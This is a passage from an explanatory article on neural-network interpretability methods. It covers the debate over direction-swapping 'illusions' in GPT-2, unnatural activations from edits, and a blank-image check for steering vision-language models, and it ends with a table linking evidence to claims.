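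Swapping from a blue input into a red one along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves the third unit unchanged. The two inputs differ along this direction only because of the first unit, but the edit changes the first two units equally. The hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (0, −1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, or blue. The swap works perfectly even though the third unit still has its value for red, because the edit has activated a dormant pathway through the second unit.

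Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives milk to someone. The researchers searched one layer's internal units for a direction that encodes which name came first. Swapping along the best direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", although swapping all the units in that layer slightly strengthened the preference. When they left out the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the effect fell to 13.5%. The effect of a direction in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, fell much less, from 140.7% to 127.5%. Values above 100% mean that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

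Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this is an ordinary fact about representations spread over several units and shouldn't be called an illusion. The swaps in GPT-2's layer changed the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time, compared with about 85% in one of their own studies, and they regard the low rate as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter without being able to change the answer alone, because several components can share a signal.

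Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, swapping along the third unit is plainly legitimate, but they calculate that only 20% of its effect remains after leaving out the part that the output weights ignore. They don't rescale the remaining part to unit length. If they did, both this direction and the supposedly illusory one would keep their whole effect. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40%, more than the legitimate one. The test can't identify the illusion in this tiny network either way, so their doubts about it are justified there. The test is more informative in GPT-2 because the output weights leave far more directions to compare.

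The edited vector (0, −1, 1) never occurs naturally, since the second unit is always 0 without editing. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that swaps often produce such unnatural activations, and proves that in some simple settings, swapping single coordinates between enough examples must produce them. These activations can be harmless, but because of them a successful swap may show what the model could do rather than what it normally does.

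Using a very flexible method to find the direction makes the problem worse. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a result by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently flexible mapping can make any network appear to implement any algorithm. Researchers can reduce the risk by swapping the whole vector first, and by choosing the colour direction before they look at the model's answers.

### Steering without a picture

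Steering has worked for several visual attributes. Theodoridis and colleagues added or subtracted the weights of their traffic-scene probes and found that the models' descriptions changed mainly in the targeted attribute. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) steers an object's image tokens from one attribute value towards another, then checks whether the model changes its answers about unrelated attributes or the object's name. One existing method in its comparison read concepts well but steered very poorly, which is further evidence that a good direction for reading is not necessarily good for steering.

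Even successful steering doesn't show that the model gets the information from the picture. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether one object was above or below another. The model was right 59% of the time, while a probe on its hidden states reached 94%. Amplifying the direction for above and below raised the model's accuracy to 79%. But when a grey rectangle replaced the picture, accuracy started at 60% and the same edit raised it by almost as much, 19 points instead of 21. The edit had mainly strengthened the model's bias toward answering "above".

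The same check would work for colour. If a colour edit makes a model answer more CLEVR questions correctly, the gain should disappear when the picture is blank. If the gain remains, the edit may only have made the model favour a common answer.

| evidence | claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A probe reads colour better from the trained model than from an untrained one | Training made colour easier for that kind of probe to read |
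| A probe fails | That kind of probe can't read colour from those activations |
| Removing colour harms answers about colour far more than random removal does, and spares answers about shape | The model relies on colour information at that point |
| Removing colour changes nothing | The model doesn't need that copy of the information for the task |
| Swapping a whole vector changes "red" to "blue" | Something in that vector affects the colour answer |
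| Swapping or adding one direction changes "red" to "blue" | The direction can control the answer; normal use requires ruling out a dormant pathway |
| An edit improves accuracy with the real picture but not with a blank one | The improvement depends on visual information |
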